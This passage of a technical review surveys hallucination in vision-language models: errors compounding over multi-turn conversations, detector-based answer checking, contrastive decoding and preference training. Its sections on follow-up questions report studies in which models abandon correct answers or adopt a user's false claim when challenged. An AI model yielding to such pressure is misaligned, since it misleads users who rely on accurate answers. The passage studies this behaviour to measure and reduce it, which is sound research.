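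Giving the models their own earlier answers raised MMHal, a hallucination score assigned by GPT-4, by 11.7 percentage points. The models also covered less of the photograph, because they repeated and elaborated on what they had already written. With their earlier answers available, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image's labels started near 26%, rose to 30–32% within the first third of the conversation, and then stayed at about 30%. Without those answers, the share was 21% to 25% after the opening turns.

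The history made these models less accurate, but the errors did not keep growing in the way "snowballing" implies. Some of the rise may be one error counted several times, since a model that keeps mentioning the same invented person adds to the count at every turn. The 11.7-point figure also depends on a poor measure. For four models, the correlation between MMHal and the number of hallucinations found by human annotators ranged from −0.02 to 0.33.

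The annotators classed 62% of the errors as invented objects and 20% as wrong attributes. The wrong attributes often appeared when a follow-up question led a model to change a correct answer.

### Errors passed between several models

The false statement can also come from another model. In a multi-agent system, several models take turns on a task, each passing its results to the next, usually as text. If the first wrongly reports two people on the beach, the second may plan a rescue for them. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (2025) found that later agents amplified such errors, and that attention to the visual tokens fell with each agent's turn.

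Its remedy, ViF, passes on selected visual tokens along with the text and increases the attention they receive. ViF improved results on eight tests with ten underlying models. Like the blending methods, it helps only if the visual tokens hold the right information. If the first agent's encoder has encoded a wetsuit as a person, passing on its tokens could spread the error.

### A false description repeated seven times

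Users may also repeat their own mistakes. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) held ten-turn conversations about 1,080 photographs. The first three questions describe an object correctly, and the other seven repeat the same false description, such as calling a train a bus. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each reply corrected the description, and their labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

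Between turn 4 and turn 10, the correction rate fell by more than 5 points in 10 of the 20 models. It fell from 36.8% to 26.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 29.9% to 14.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but stayed at about 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate varied far more between models than between turns. Overall, GPT-4.1 corrected 59% of the false descriptions and GPT-5 only 8%.

A model can answer well without correcting the user's mistake. Asked about "the bus on the tracks", GPT-5.4 replied that it appeared to be at a station platform, which is a helpful answer about the train. A model may also not repeat a correction it has already made, which could account for part of the fall in correction rates. On average, the models corrected 56% of wrong identities but only 15% of wrong locations, perhaps because it is usually clear which object the user means even when the location is wrong.

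In all these photographs, the false description still refers to something visible. But if a user asks about "the two people" in a photograph of an empty beach, any answer that describes them is false because the photograph shows no one.

### Three ways to follow up

Asking a model "Are you sure?" gives it little information and suggests no other answer, but can still change its reply. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the question changed an average of 46% of answers across ten text models and seven tasks. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) tested small VLMs with two requests to reconsider, followed by a stated false answer. Gemma-3-4B and Claude Haiku 3 changed 59% to 62% of their answers at the first request. Such models would look very deferential in a test with a single score, even though they made these changes before any false answer was suggested.

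A contradiction, such as "No, there are three", gives the model a specific answer to adopt. In *PRISM-VLM*, when models changed their answer after being told a false one, they switched to the false one 86% of the time. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared contradictions with bare challenges in about 760,000 replayed exchanges with 11 leading models. The models that gave way most to bare challenges were not in general those that gave way most to contradictions, so a model's result on one is a poor guide to its result on the other.

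The user's tone may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), strong disagreement changed many answers and a mild suggestion changed almost none, though the mild suggestion was tested on only 130 images. An earlier study of image questions found that a suggestive tone had the largest effect. Tone may affect moral judgements differently from answers about visual facts.

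The third kind of follow-up directs the model to part of the image, for example "Describe the sand on either side of each surfboard." It neither suggests an answer nor presupposes that people are there. "Where are the two people standing?" also asks about a place, but it repeats the error. The last turn of MM-Snowball only roughly indicates how such requests would work, because that turn refers to the whole image.

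General instructions to look at the image do not reliably help. When Zhong and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5-7B to answer based on the given image, its accuracy after a false description fell slightly, from 15.0% to 13.4%. In tests by Hosseini and colleagues, an instruction to look for key details increased false reports. Asking the model to describe a named area at least gives the user something to compare with the photograph.

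When a user pushes back, a model's new description of an image may reflect that pressure rather than what the image shows. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) therefore tracks whether the model's account of the image in its written reasoning changes after the pushback.

### Corrected errors and abandoned answers

Suppose a follow-up corrects 60% of a model's wrong answers. This sounds useful, but the value depends on how many right answers the model abandons. If p is the accuracy before the follow-up, c the share of wrong answers corrected and a the share of right answers abandoned, the accuracy afterwards is

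p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × c.

The follow-up helps only if (1 − p) × c is greater than p × a, where p is the share of first answers that are correct, c is the share of wrong answers the follow-up corrects, and a is the share of correct answers it makes wrong. In the invented audit described earlier, the model falsely reported people in 30 of 100 photographs that contained surfboards but no people, and in 5 of 100 that contained neither. Suppose c is 60% and a is 20%. With surfboards, the follow-up corrects 18 answers and makes 14 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rises from 70% to 74%. Without surfboards, it corrects 3 and makes 19 wrong, so accuracy falls from 95% to 79%.

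Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, measured both effects on yes-or-no questions about images, including some about presence and number. They inserted either the right or the wrong answer as the model's first reply, then added "I don't think that's right. Please answer again." The table gives the scores for the second answer. Higher is better, and the best score in the experiment was 795.

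| Model | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 313 | 605 |
| InternVL2-76B | 477 | 770 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 595 | 497 |
| GPT-4o | 513 | 763 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 735 | 657 |

Qwen2-VL-72B has the highest total because it kept most of its right answers, although it ranks only third on corrections, where InternVL2-76B is best. Corrections alone are a poor measure, since a model that reversed every answer when contradicted would get a perfect score for them and zero for keeping right answers. Yes-or-no questions also make correction easy, because there is only one other answer to give. On a counting question, a model that drops "two" for the empty beach may switch to "three", which is also wrong.

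*PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) also counts errors corrected and errors introduced. One of its questions, very close to the beach example, is how many people are in an image that has none, with the false hint "I see a man with a turban." The hints come with the question, not in a later turn. The true hint for this image states that there are no people, so a model could correct its error merely by agreeing. The rates of errors corrected and errors introduced are both shares of all questions, so a model that is right 95% of the time can't have a correction rate above 5%.

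Training a model to reject misleading objections can make it reject valid ones too, as Pi and colleagues found. In a text-only study, *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models trained this way accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of true corrections.

Space to reason seems to help a model tell whether its earlier answer was right or wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), which also studied text models, reports that models that could not finish their reasoning were about as likely to change right answers as wrong ones. With enough room, their tendency to correct wrong answers became stronger than their tendency to abandon right ones. A program that accepts only an integer could therefore make asking "are you sure?" more harmful than necessary.

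### When the history helps

A correct history can help a great deal. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the false description with a true one, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose to 89.3%, 18 points higher than with no history. The true description often supplied the answer, as the false one had. Similarly, a user who was at the beach and says it was empty gives the model evidence that may not be in the photograph.

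A question that openly contradicts the image can also lead a model to check the image again, at least if the model is a stronger one. In MM-Snowball, the third question names the false detail and the fourth replaces it with a pronoun. Ten of the 11 models did worse on the fourth, several by more than 25 points. The questions differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that models notice a conflict with the image more easily when asked "What are the two people on the sand wearing?" than when asked "What are they wearing?"

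A follow-up question in the same conversation may not expose an error, because the model reads its earlier answer and may try to stay consistent with it. After counting two people, for example, it may answer "yes" to "Is anyone there?" In a new conversation, it may answer "no", which shows that one of the answers is wrong. The user can then give the model both answers and ask it to describe the sand, without saying which answer to prefer. If the answers match, they are still only weak evidence that people are there, because the image still contains the surfboards that may have prompted the first answer.

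Earlier turns do the most harm when they contain an unchecked claim that later questions build on, especially once the model has endorsed it. *Flattery in Motion* (2025) scored how readily video models accepted a later correction. The average score was 22.75 when a user's blunt false statement had caused the error, but 4.26 when the model had explicitly endorsed the falsehood.

Restarting the conversation removes the false claim along with everything useful. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, propose a more selective method for text conversations in which an assistant has misunderstood what the user wants. After the user rejects a proposal, their program estimates the probability that each earlier interpretation was wrong. It keeps those unlikely to be wrong, asks the user about the doubtful ones and deletes those that are almost certainly wrong. Across four subject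 areas, this reduced the average number of extra turns needed to recover by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative.

In the beach example, the program would treat "two people" as one entry that it could check or delete while keeping others, such as the user's remark that the photograph dates from January. But it would start only after someone objected, and a user who cannot see the photograph has no reason to object.

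## Checking the answer with detectors, crops and other outside evidence

A program can check a model's answer even when the user cannot see the photograph. It picks out the claim in the answer (such as "two people"), obtains separate evidence about the image, and compares the two. If they agree, the program passes the answer on. Otherwise, it can change the answer, decline to give one, or ask a person to look at the photograph. A lifeguard service would probably want a person to look, whereas a photo library could leave the number out of the caption.

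### Boxes, scores and thresholds

The separate evidence often comes from an object detector, which draws a box around each match and gives it a score between 0 and 1. To count people, a program counts the boxes that score above a chosen threshold.

Lowering a detector's threshold generally means fewer misses but more false reports. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.4 for "person" to a wetsuit on a fence, and the same score to a distant surfer in another photograph. A threshold of 0.5 excludes both, so the detector misses the surfer. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 to include the surfer also makes the detector count the wetsuit as a person.

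The best confidence threshold for a detector depends on the purpose. For DASH, Augustin and colleagues wanted images that almost certainly did not show the object, so they kept only those with a detector confidence below 0.1. A program that counted people by counting every box above 0.1 would probably report far too many.

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model from Meta that finds and outlines every instance of a named thing. It splits the score into two parts:

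score of a region = P(object is in the image) × P(region shows the object | object is in the image)

If the wetsuit looks very much like a person, the second factor might be 0.9. But if the first is only 0.3, the score is 0.27, below the 0.5 threshold that Carion and colleagues use in their tests.

SAM 3 estimates the first factor from the whole image, because the surroundings help with recognition. Surfboards could therefore make it more likely to report people, as they can with a VLM. To counter this, the researchers trained SAM 3 with "hard negatives", the names of absent things that the model is likely to report. In a shorter training run, adding 30 of these per image raised its score for judging whether an object was present. The score rose from 0.44 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while its accuracy in locating objects hardly changed. The finished model scored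 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people.

*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialised counting programs consistently beat VLMs in controlled tests. On PixMo-Count, a set of photographs with few objects, SAM 3 gave the exact number for 86.2% of the photographs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78.2%. VLMs have improved since then. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 92.2% of a sample of 90 photographs from the same set. A detector can still be a useful check on a VLM that counts more accurately, provided the two make different mistakes.

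### Adding detections to the question

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *GroundCount*, gave five small open VLMs the results of a detector, YOLOv13x, which takes about a tenth of a second per image. The program drops every box with a score below 0.5 and divides the image into a grid of nine cells. For each remaining box, it writes the object's name, a number, the cell that contains the centre of the box, and the score, as in "person 2 upper-center: 0.93". It then adds this list to the user's question and gives both to the VLM with the image.

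The test used the yes-or-no counting questions from *PhD*, such as "Are there 2 bowls in the image?"

| Model | Without detections | With detections |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| R-4B | 73.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| Molmo2-4B | 67.4% | 74.9% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 64.0% | 62.5% |

The detector alone scored 72.8%. Four of the models beat it when given both the list and the image. InternVL3.5 did worse with the list than without it, and about 10 points worse than the detector alone.

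The best result, Ovis2.5's 81.3% with the detector's help, leaves a lot of room for improvement. Alone, Ovis2.5 was wrong on 25.3% of the questions and the detector on 27.2%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 7% of the questions, and a perfect method of choosing between them would score about 93%. The lower actual score suggests that either the errors overlap considerably or the model often follows the wrong source.

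The format of the list also mattered. Four of the five models did better when Chen and colleagues left out the scores, and three (R-4B, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5) did better without the positions. InternVL3.5 gained 4.8 points without the scores and 4.4 without the positions. Either gain would put it above its result with no list. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model's design is incompatible with written detections, but it may just need a shorter list.

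Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 made all five models less accurate, by 1.3 to 16.9 points. Molmo2 fell to 58.0% and Ovis2.5 to 66.3%, both far below their scores without detections. The extra false boxes evidently outweighed any real objects the lower threshold recovered. Chen and colleagues compared only these two thresholds, so another might work better than 0.5.

On Ovis2.5, they also tried merging the detector's internal features with the VLM's visual tokens, using a small additional network. They trained this in four ways. The best scored 78.0%, and two scored below the unaided model. Using the merged features and the list together gave 78.2%. The list alone was more accurate than any of these and required no training. It also cut the average response time from 10.0 to 7.8 seconds, because the model wrote less reasoning. In *LGCount (2026)*, a VLM describes what to count and where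 it is, and a specialised counter produces the number.

Chen and colleagues compared question types only for models that weren't given detections. The five models averaged 69.8% on counting, 78.2% on positions, 84.8% on whether an object was present, and 85.6% on attributes such as colour. Counting therefore had the most room for improvement, apart from questions about mood, which are more subjective. It is unknown whether the list of detections would make models less likely to report objects that aren't there.

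For the empty beach, the detector's list would contain six surfboards and no line about people. The VLM would have to infer from the missing line that nobody is there, but it might instead answer as if the detector had missed people who were there. A line such as "person: none found" would be clearer.

### Correcting a finished answer

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023), an early correction method, revises an answer after a VLM has written it. The language model GPT-3.5, which does not receive the image, lists the objects in the answer and writes questions about their attributes. Grounding DINO checks whether each object is present and how many there are, and a separate model answers the questions about attributes. The program turns the results into statements such as "There are 2 dogs", and it states absence explicitly, as in "There is no person". GPT-3.5 then rewrites the answer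 to fit these statements, changing as little as possible, and adds the coordinates of Grounding DINO's bounding boxes so that a reader can check them.

The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar method that starts from several proposed captions. A language model checks them with detectors and then writes a final version.

Yin and colleagues tested Woodpecker on a small version of POPE with 50 photographs. The table shows the results for the adversarial version, which asks about absent objects that often appear in other photographs alongside the objects pictured. The rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, and each is based on 150 questions.

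| Model | False reports, before | False reports, after | Objects recognised, before | Objects recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 84.0% | 17.3% | 96.7% | 79.3% |
| Otter | 58.0% | 13.3% | 91.3% | 79.3% |
| LLaVA | 38.0% | 16.0% | 84.7% | 77.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.3% | 15.3% | 41.3% | 80.0% |

The models differed widely before correction but hardly at all afterwards, so the corrected answers seem to depend much more on Grounding DINO than on the original models. Three of the four models also recognised fewer real objects after correction.

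This was a good exchange in 2023. Many newer models already score higher on POPE than these corrected answers did, so the same correction would probably make their answers worse. If a program always replaces the VLM's answer with the detector's, its accuracy cannot exceed the detector's.

Woodpecker also raised LLaVA's score on the counting part of MME, another yes-or-no test, from 95 to 160 out of 200. Yin and colleagues ran the detector without the question-answering model and found that the detector accounted for most of the gains on presence and counting questions.

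### Feedback that names the invented object

A program can also tell the model about the error and ask it to try again, instead of rewriting the answer itself. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this for AI systems that control robots. For example, a robot might receive an instruction to put knives in a dishwasher when the kitchen has no dishwasher. Most of the tests gave the models a written list of the objects in the scene, so they did not have to recognise anything in an image.

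The general feedback was that the previous response was "inconsistent with the scene information". The specific feedback named the invented objects (for example, "The scene does not contain" a dishwasher). Both included a request to refine the answer. The table shows how often the plans mentioned the absent objects being tested. It covers two situations, one in which the instruction mentioned extra objects that were not in the scene and one in which the scene had none of the objects the task required.

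| Model | Situation | First plan | General feedback | Objects named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Extra objects | 60.5% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Extra objects | 81.0% | 65.5% | 5.3% |
| Qwen-14B | Extra objects | 72.7% | 47.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | All required objects absent | 66.5% | 59.1% | 25.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | All required objects absent | 66.8% | 60.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-14B | All required objects absent | 70.7% | 55.4% | 42.4% |

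Naming the absent objects worked far better, but the researchers knew exactly which ones they were. A real detector would sometimes list a present object as absent, and the model might drop it just as readily. *PRISM-VLM* found that small VLMs often adopt a false answer when someone states it.

The advantage also depends on the measure. When all the required objects were absent, Chakraborty and colleagues calculated the share of objects in each plan that did not exist. For Qwen-14B, this share was 18.9% after general feedback and 20.8% after specific feedback. For Gemma-2, it was about 38% to 39% after either. The models may have replaced the named objects with other absent ones, or mentioned fewer real objects.

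A plan can be wrong even if it invents no objects. In one example, a model turned on the shower because there was no washing machine. When required objects were missing and the models received no feedback, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused or returned an empty plan in 74% of the responses that invented nothing, compared with 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19% for Llama-3.3-70B. A program that corrects a model should therefore let the model say that the task is impossible or that the answer is zero.

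A smaller experiment supports giving a model both the image and a written list, as GroundCount does. When the instructions mentioned extra objects, Gemma-3-12B included them 36.7% of the time with only the image, 33.0% with only the list and 24.1% with both. The other two VLMs tested also did best with both. The list in this experiment was accurate, but a detector's list may contain errors.

### When the model looks again by itself

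Some systems let the VLM gather the extra evidence itself by cropping or enlarging the image, or by marking objects as it counts. A model may not use these tools even when it has them. For example, o4-mini cropped or enlarged the image for fewer than a third of the questions.

Jia and colleagues therefore built marking into the procedure. Nine models could place numbered tags on an image, receive the tagged image back, and add more tags before answering. In another version, they could also crop the image, grey out objects they had counted and add a grid. None of these tools recognises objects, so the VLM alone decided what to tag.

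On photographs with 2 to 10 objects, tagging raised the scores of four models, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain, from 65.6% to 78.9%, was too large to attribute to chance. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, the tools did not reliably help any model. On images of dots, tagging reduced GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 48% to 18%. The models that placed tags least precisely were generally the ones that lost accuracy.

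The models also rarely revised their work. When asked whether it had left anything untagged, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed tags a second time in only 17.2% of cases. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 45.5% when Jia and colleagues removed that prompt. With the prompt, it more often gave a total higher than its number of tags, possibly because the question suggested that something was missing. Only 17% of those higher totals were right.

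Placing one tag at a time reduced false tags. For Flash-Lite, tags that marked no real object fell from 21.6 to 6.1 per 100 real objects. But its accuracy stayed about the same because it often stopped before it had tagged everything. The procedure also cost 12 to 15 times as much.

Every image in these tests contained something to count, so the tests do not show whether the tools help when the right answer is zero. The closest evidence comes from a version that divided the image into four overlapping parts and had the model list the objects in each. On the crowded photographs, Flash-Lite's accuracy was 3.0%. It counted objects on the borders twice and reported objects in empty parts. In tests of LVLM-Count, which also divides images, VLMs likewise often reported objects in empty parts unless the prompt allowed for zero.

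A VLM can also call a detector. Carion and colleagues describe an agent in which a VLM chooses a phrase, SAM 3 outlines whatever in the image matches it, and the VLM checks the outlines and tries other phrases until the result is satisfactory. On a test of finding things from complex descriptions, which did not measure counting, this agent scored 77.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 65.0 for the best earlier method.

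Repeated searches for people in a photo of an empty beach could make a false match more likely. Suppose the VLM searches for "person", "surfer", "swimmer", "man" and "woman", and each search has a 3% chance of a false match. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. A program could limit this risk by fixing the phrases in advance and recording the searches that found nothing.

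### When the detector makes the same mistake

A check is most useful when its errors are unrelated to the model's. Suppose the VLM is wrong on 10% of images and the detector on 5%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of images. But if the detector is wrong on 30% of the images that the VLM gets wrong, both are wrong on 3%.

For 1,000 photographs and a yes-or-no question, the invented figures work out as follows:

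| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 880 |
| Only the VLM wrong | 95 | 70 |
| Only the detector wrong | 45 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 30 |

When the two programs share errors, they agree on 910 photographs instead of 860, so the check looks more reassuring. But about 3.3% of the agreed answers are wrong, compared with 0.6% when the errors are independent. Having a person settle every disagreement would not correct any of these errors, because the programs agree on them. The check is slightly safer for counts, since two wrong counts may differ.

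Detectors and VLMs could share errors because both learn from photographs in which the same objects appear together. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how much five families of vision models rely on these pairings. They compared how well each model recognised an object in COCO photographs that also contained its usual companions and in photographs that contained unusual ones. Every family did worse with unusual companions. Grounding DINO's average precision, which measures how well it finds and locates objects, fell from 57.7% to 51.4%.

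These photographs may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the object. On generated scenes, which allowed more control, Grounding DINO's gap was only 2.4 points. That figure may be too low, because the researchers had used Grounding DINO itself to discard scenes with unintended objects. The experiment shows that detectors rely on context too, but it concerns objects that are present, so it doesn't measure how often a surfboard leads both a detector and a VLM to report a person who isn't there.

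Other tests can also hide shared errors. *When Prompts Override Vision* uses Grounding DINO to help decide which objects are absent, so a checker built on the same detector would have an unfair advantage on that test. DASH collects only images on which the VLM reports an object and the detector does not, so it leaves out errors that both make.

To estimate the overlap, an auditor needs photographs that people have labelled. The auditor can take the photographs of empty beaches where the VLM reports a person and count how often the detector reports one too. The overlap cannot be calculated from the detector's overall error rate, which is 5% in the example.

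### Unfamiliar objects, crowds and pictures of people

Detectors are less reliable on objects that were rare in their training data. SAM 3's average precision was 61.0% on 13 varied image sets but only 15.2% on a collection with many specialised categories. Training it on ten examples per category raised the 15.2% to 36.5%. If a detector hasn't learned to recognise a machine part, its failure to find one is very weak evidence that the part is missing.

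Annotators preparing SAM 3's training data could outline several small objects as one group if they were hard to separate, so a program that counts SAM 3's outlines might count a group of distant swimmers as one person. When the VLM and the detector differ slightly on a large count, the cause is probably ordinary miscounting, but a difference between zero and two deserves more attention.

Reflections and pictures within an image are difficult because the detector may correctly recognize what they show. If a poster on the beach shows two surfers, a detector may return two high-scoring "person" boxes, and raising the threshold won't remove them. A VLM that correctly answers that there are zero people on the beach would then seem to be wrong, and an automatic correction would introduce an error. Cropping could make this worse by cutting off the edge of the poster, which helps show that the surfers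 are in a picture.

In such cases the VLM can check the detector. Carion and colleagues trained a VLM to judge whether SAM 3 had found every instance of an object. Replacing SAM 3's own prediction of whether an object was present with the VLM's raised the score on that task from 0.82 to 0.86. For the poster, a program could show the VLM each box with some of its surroundings and ask whether the box contains a real person, a reflection or a picture.

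## Correcting the model by changing its decoding or its training

An external check corrects answers but leaves the model unchanged. Developers who control the model can also train it further or change its decoding, which is how it picks each word from its scores.

### Subtracting the scores for a degraded image

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice, on the real image and on a degraded copy. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced a well-known version that degrades the copy with random noise. If the noise hides most of the picture, a remaining preference for "yes" probably comes from the words. With v for the real image, v′ for the noisy one, x for the question and α for the weight of the correction, the new score of each possible word y is

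new score(y) = (1 + α) × score(y | v, x) − α × score(y | v′, x).

Suppose a model scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 1.8 when asked whether anyone is on the empty beach. On the noisy copy, it scores them at 1.9 and 1.0. With α = 1, the new scores are

"yes": 2 × 2.0 − 1.9 = 2.1

"no": 2 × 1.8 − 1.0 = 2.6

and the answer changes to "no". The correction works here because "yes" has a lead of only 0.2 on the real image but 0.9 on the noisy one. If "no" had led by 0.9 on the noisy image, the lead of "yes" would have grown to 2 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.3, and the correction would have strengthened the false answer.

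If the noise hides the surfboards, the subtraction can't cancel their influence, because that influence is missing from the scores for the noisy image. With α = 1, the formula doubles it. Contrastive decoding is therefore better suited to correcting language priors than to correcting spurious cues in the image.

### Gains from answering "yes" more often

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that adding noise to images usually made models answer "no" more often, apparently because it hid the objects they were asked about. On POPE's random questions about COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with the real images and 28.2% with the noisy ones. Subtracting the scores from the noisy images therefore produced more "yes" answers, the reverse of the beach example. This raised accuracy on these questions because half the correct answers are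 "yes" and the model had been giving too few.

The researchers tested two tricks that only make the model more likely to answer "yes", to show how little such a gain proves. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

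| Method | Accuracy, random questions | Accuracy, adversarial questions | False reports, adversarial | Objects recognised, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 87.1% | 83.6% | 9.0% | 76.2% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 81.9% | 21.2% | 85.0% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 83.7% | 10.3% | 77.7% |
| Close calls changed to "yes" | 89.6% | 83.6% | 16.5% | 83.7% |

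Contrastive decoding more than doubled false reports on adversarial questions, such as whether there are people in a photograph of surfboards, but the original 2023 results are mixed. On one set of adversarial questions, the published precision and recall imply that false reports rose from 29% to 37% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 20% to 24% for Qwen-VL, but fell from 43% to 36% for InstructBLIP. Accuracy rose for all three models.

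Some of the reported gains come from a rule that contrastive decoding usually includes, which discards any word much less likely than the top word on the real image. The rule keeps the subtraction from promoting absurd answers. When asked about an absent phone, for example, LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling from these probabilities would sometimes produce the false "yes", but the rule discards it. On adversarial questions about GQA, another image collection, the rule alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and the full method reached 76.4%. A developer can get the rule's benefit by always choosing the most likely word.

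Yin, Si and Wang also tested descriptions, where a preference for "yes" can't help. The share of descriptions containing a hallucinated object rose from 21.6% to 25.4%. They give only one example of counting, in which LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported four uncut fruits. As they added more noise, it answered "3", "2" and "0". Contrastive decoding left the answer at four.

*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports the imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers alongside accuracy, which makes shifts toward one answer easier to notice. Its method reduced this imbalance and, according to the paper, also reduced errors about number. But a balanced total can still hide false reports of objects if missed objects offset them.

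### Intervening when an error seems likely

Contrastive decoding normally changes the scores for every word, including those the model would have got right. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it only when a small classifier predicts a hallucination.

The classifier was trained on a model's descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs, with the COCO labels used to identify invented objects. Its inputs were how much attention went to the image, the prompt and the earlier output during the words leading up to each object, and how widely that attention was spread. From these, it learned to predict whether the object about to be named was invented or real. Its AUROC was 0.91 for both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B.

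In use, the classifier reads these measurements for the last few words and switches contrastive decoding on or off. It still switched it on for about 70% of words. To check that the timing mattered, Hu and colleagues compared it with switching on at random equally often. These are averages over five contrastive methods on 100 photographs:

| Contrastive decoding | Mentioned objects that are invented | Descriptions with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
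|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.5% | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| At every word | 13.1% | 36.4% | 40.7% |
| At random, 70% of words | 14.6% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| When HALMES predicts an error | 12.3% | 32.4% | 44.8% |

The timing seems to matter. The models also mentioned more real objects, though in the larger COCO test this coverage rose in some combinations and fell slightly in others.

HALMES compares less favourably with ordinary decoding. On AMBER, another test of descriptions, 35% to 36% of Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions contained a hallucination with ordinary decoding, compared with 37% to 40% with HALMES across all five methods. HALMES often repaired harm done by contrastive decoding, but this model would have done better on this test with neither. InternVL3.5-8B did benefit in most combinations.

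The main results include no separate score for counting. HALMES is also poorly suited to questions like "How many people are there?", because a one-word answer has no preceding words where the classifier could detect a developing error.

### Rebalancing vision and language

*Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) proposed ACE, a method based on the idea that the model retains the visual evidence but language priors suppress it. ACE pastes an object that doesn't belong onto the background, such as a fire truck in an underwater scene, instead of adding noise. It picks the object least similar to the image from a library of 500.

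ACE then compares the visual tokens before and after the pasting. It gives more weight to those that barely changed, on the theory that they represent real objects, and feeds some of this filtered information into the model's middle layers. The final scores combine three runs:

new score = original score − λ × score with the pasted object + 0.4 × score from the stable tokens

λ = exp(−100 × D)

D measures how much the pasted object changed the model's prediction. If the prediction didn't change, D is 0 and λ is 1, so the first two terms cancel and only the stable tokens determine the answer. If D is 0.05, λ is below 0.01 and almost nothing is subtracted.

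The reasoning is that a prediction based on the image should change when the image does. But a fire truck on the sand shouldn't change a correct answer about people, so an unchanged prediction is weak evidence of a language prior. Surfboards would probably also produce stable tokens, and ACE would then preserve the misleading cue.

On POPE's adversarial questions, ACE raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 80.1% to 84.7%, but it also seems to have made the model answer "no" much more often. The published scores imply that false reports fell from about 24% to 4%, while recognition of real objects fell from about 84% to 73%. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, however, argue from the F1 scores that ACE doesn't simply produce more "no" answers.

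ACE was tested on counting, but only with yes-or-no questions. With ACE, LLaVA-1.5's score on the counting part of MME rose from 112 to 130 out of 200. The method takes 2.2 times as long per word as ordinary decoding, and all four models tested date from 2023 or 2024.

### Changing what the training data reward

Further training can weaken the association itself. In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 training images with surfboards also contained people. Adding 800 images of surfboards without people would make the two cases equally common, so a surfboard alone would no longer favour the answer "people".

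Training on balanced images can cause errors when the picture is unclear. In the grainy photograph from that example, the view was four times as likely if nobody was there as if people were. A model trained on the balanced images would put the chance of people at 20% and answer "no". But if nine in ten new photographs with surfboards still contain people, the true chance is 69%, and most of these answers would be wrong. So a remedy for false reports can make a model miss objects even when it works as intended. After Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on misleading images from DASH, for instance, its accuracy rose on such images but fell slightly on POPE.

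Pairs made by editing an image give developers closer control over which cues a model can use. If one version of a beach photograph shows a surfer and the other doesn't, the model can't use the surroundings to tell them apart. But if the answer for every edited image is "no", it can use traces of the editing instead. Developers can counter this by also editing images without removing the object.

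A third approach changes the answers instead of the images. A preference pair consists of two answers about the same image, one that fits it and one that fits it less well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the better answer. With g for the grounded answer, h for the hallucinated one, P for the model's current probabilities and P₀ for those before training, it minimises

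loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(g) / P₀(g)) − log(P(h) / P₀(h))]),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. If training raises the grounded answer from 20% to 30% and lowers the hallucinated one from 40% to 20%, the bracket grows from 0 to log 3, about 1.1, and the loss falls. It would also fall if both answers became less likely, as long as the hallucinated one fell by a larger factor.

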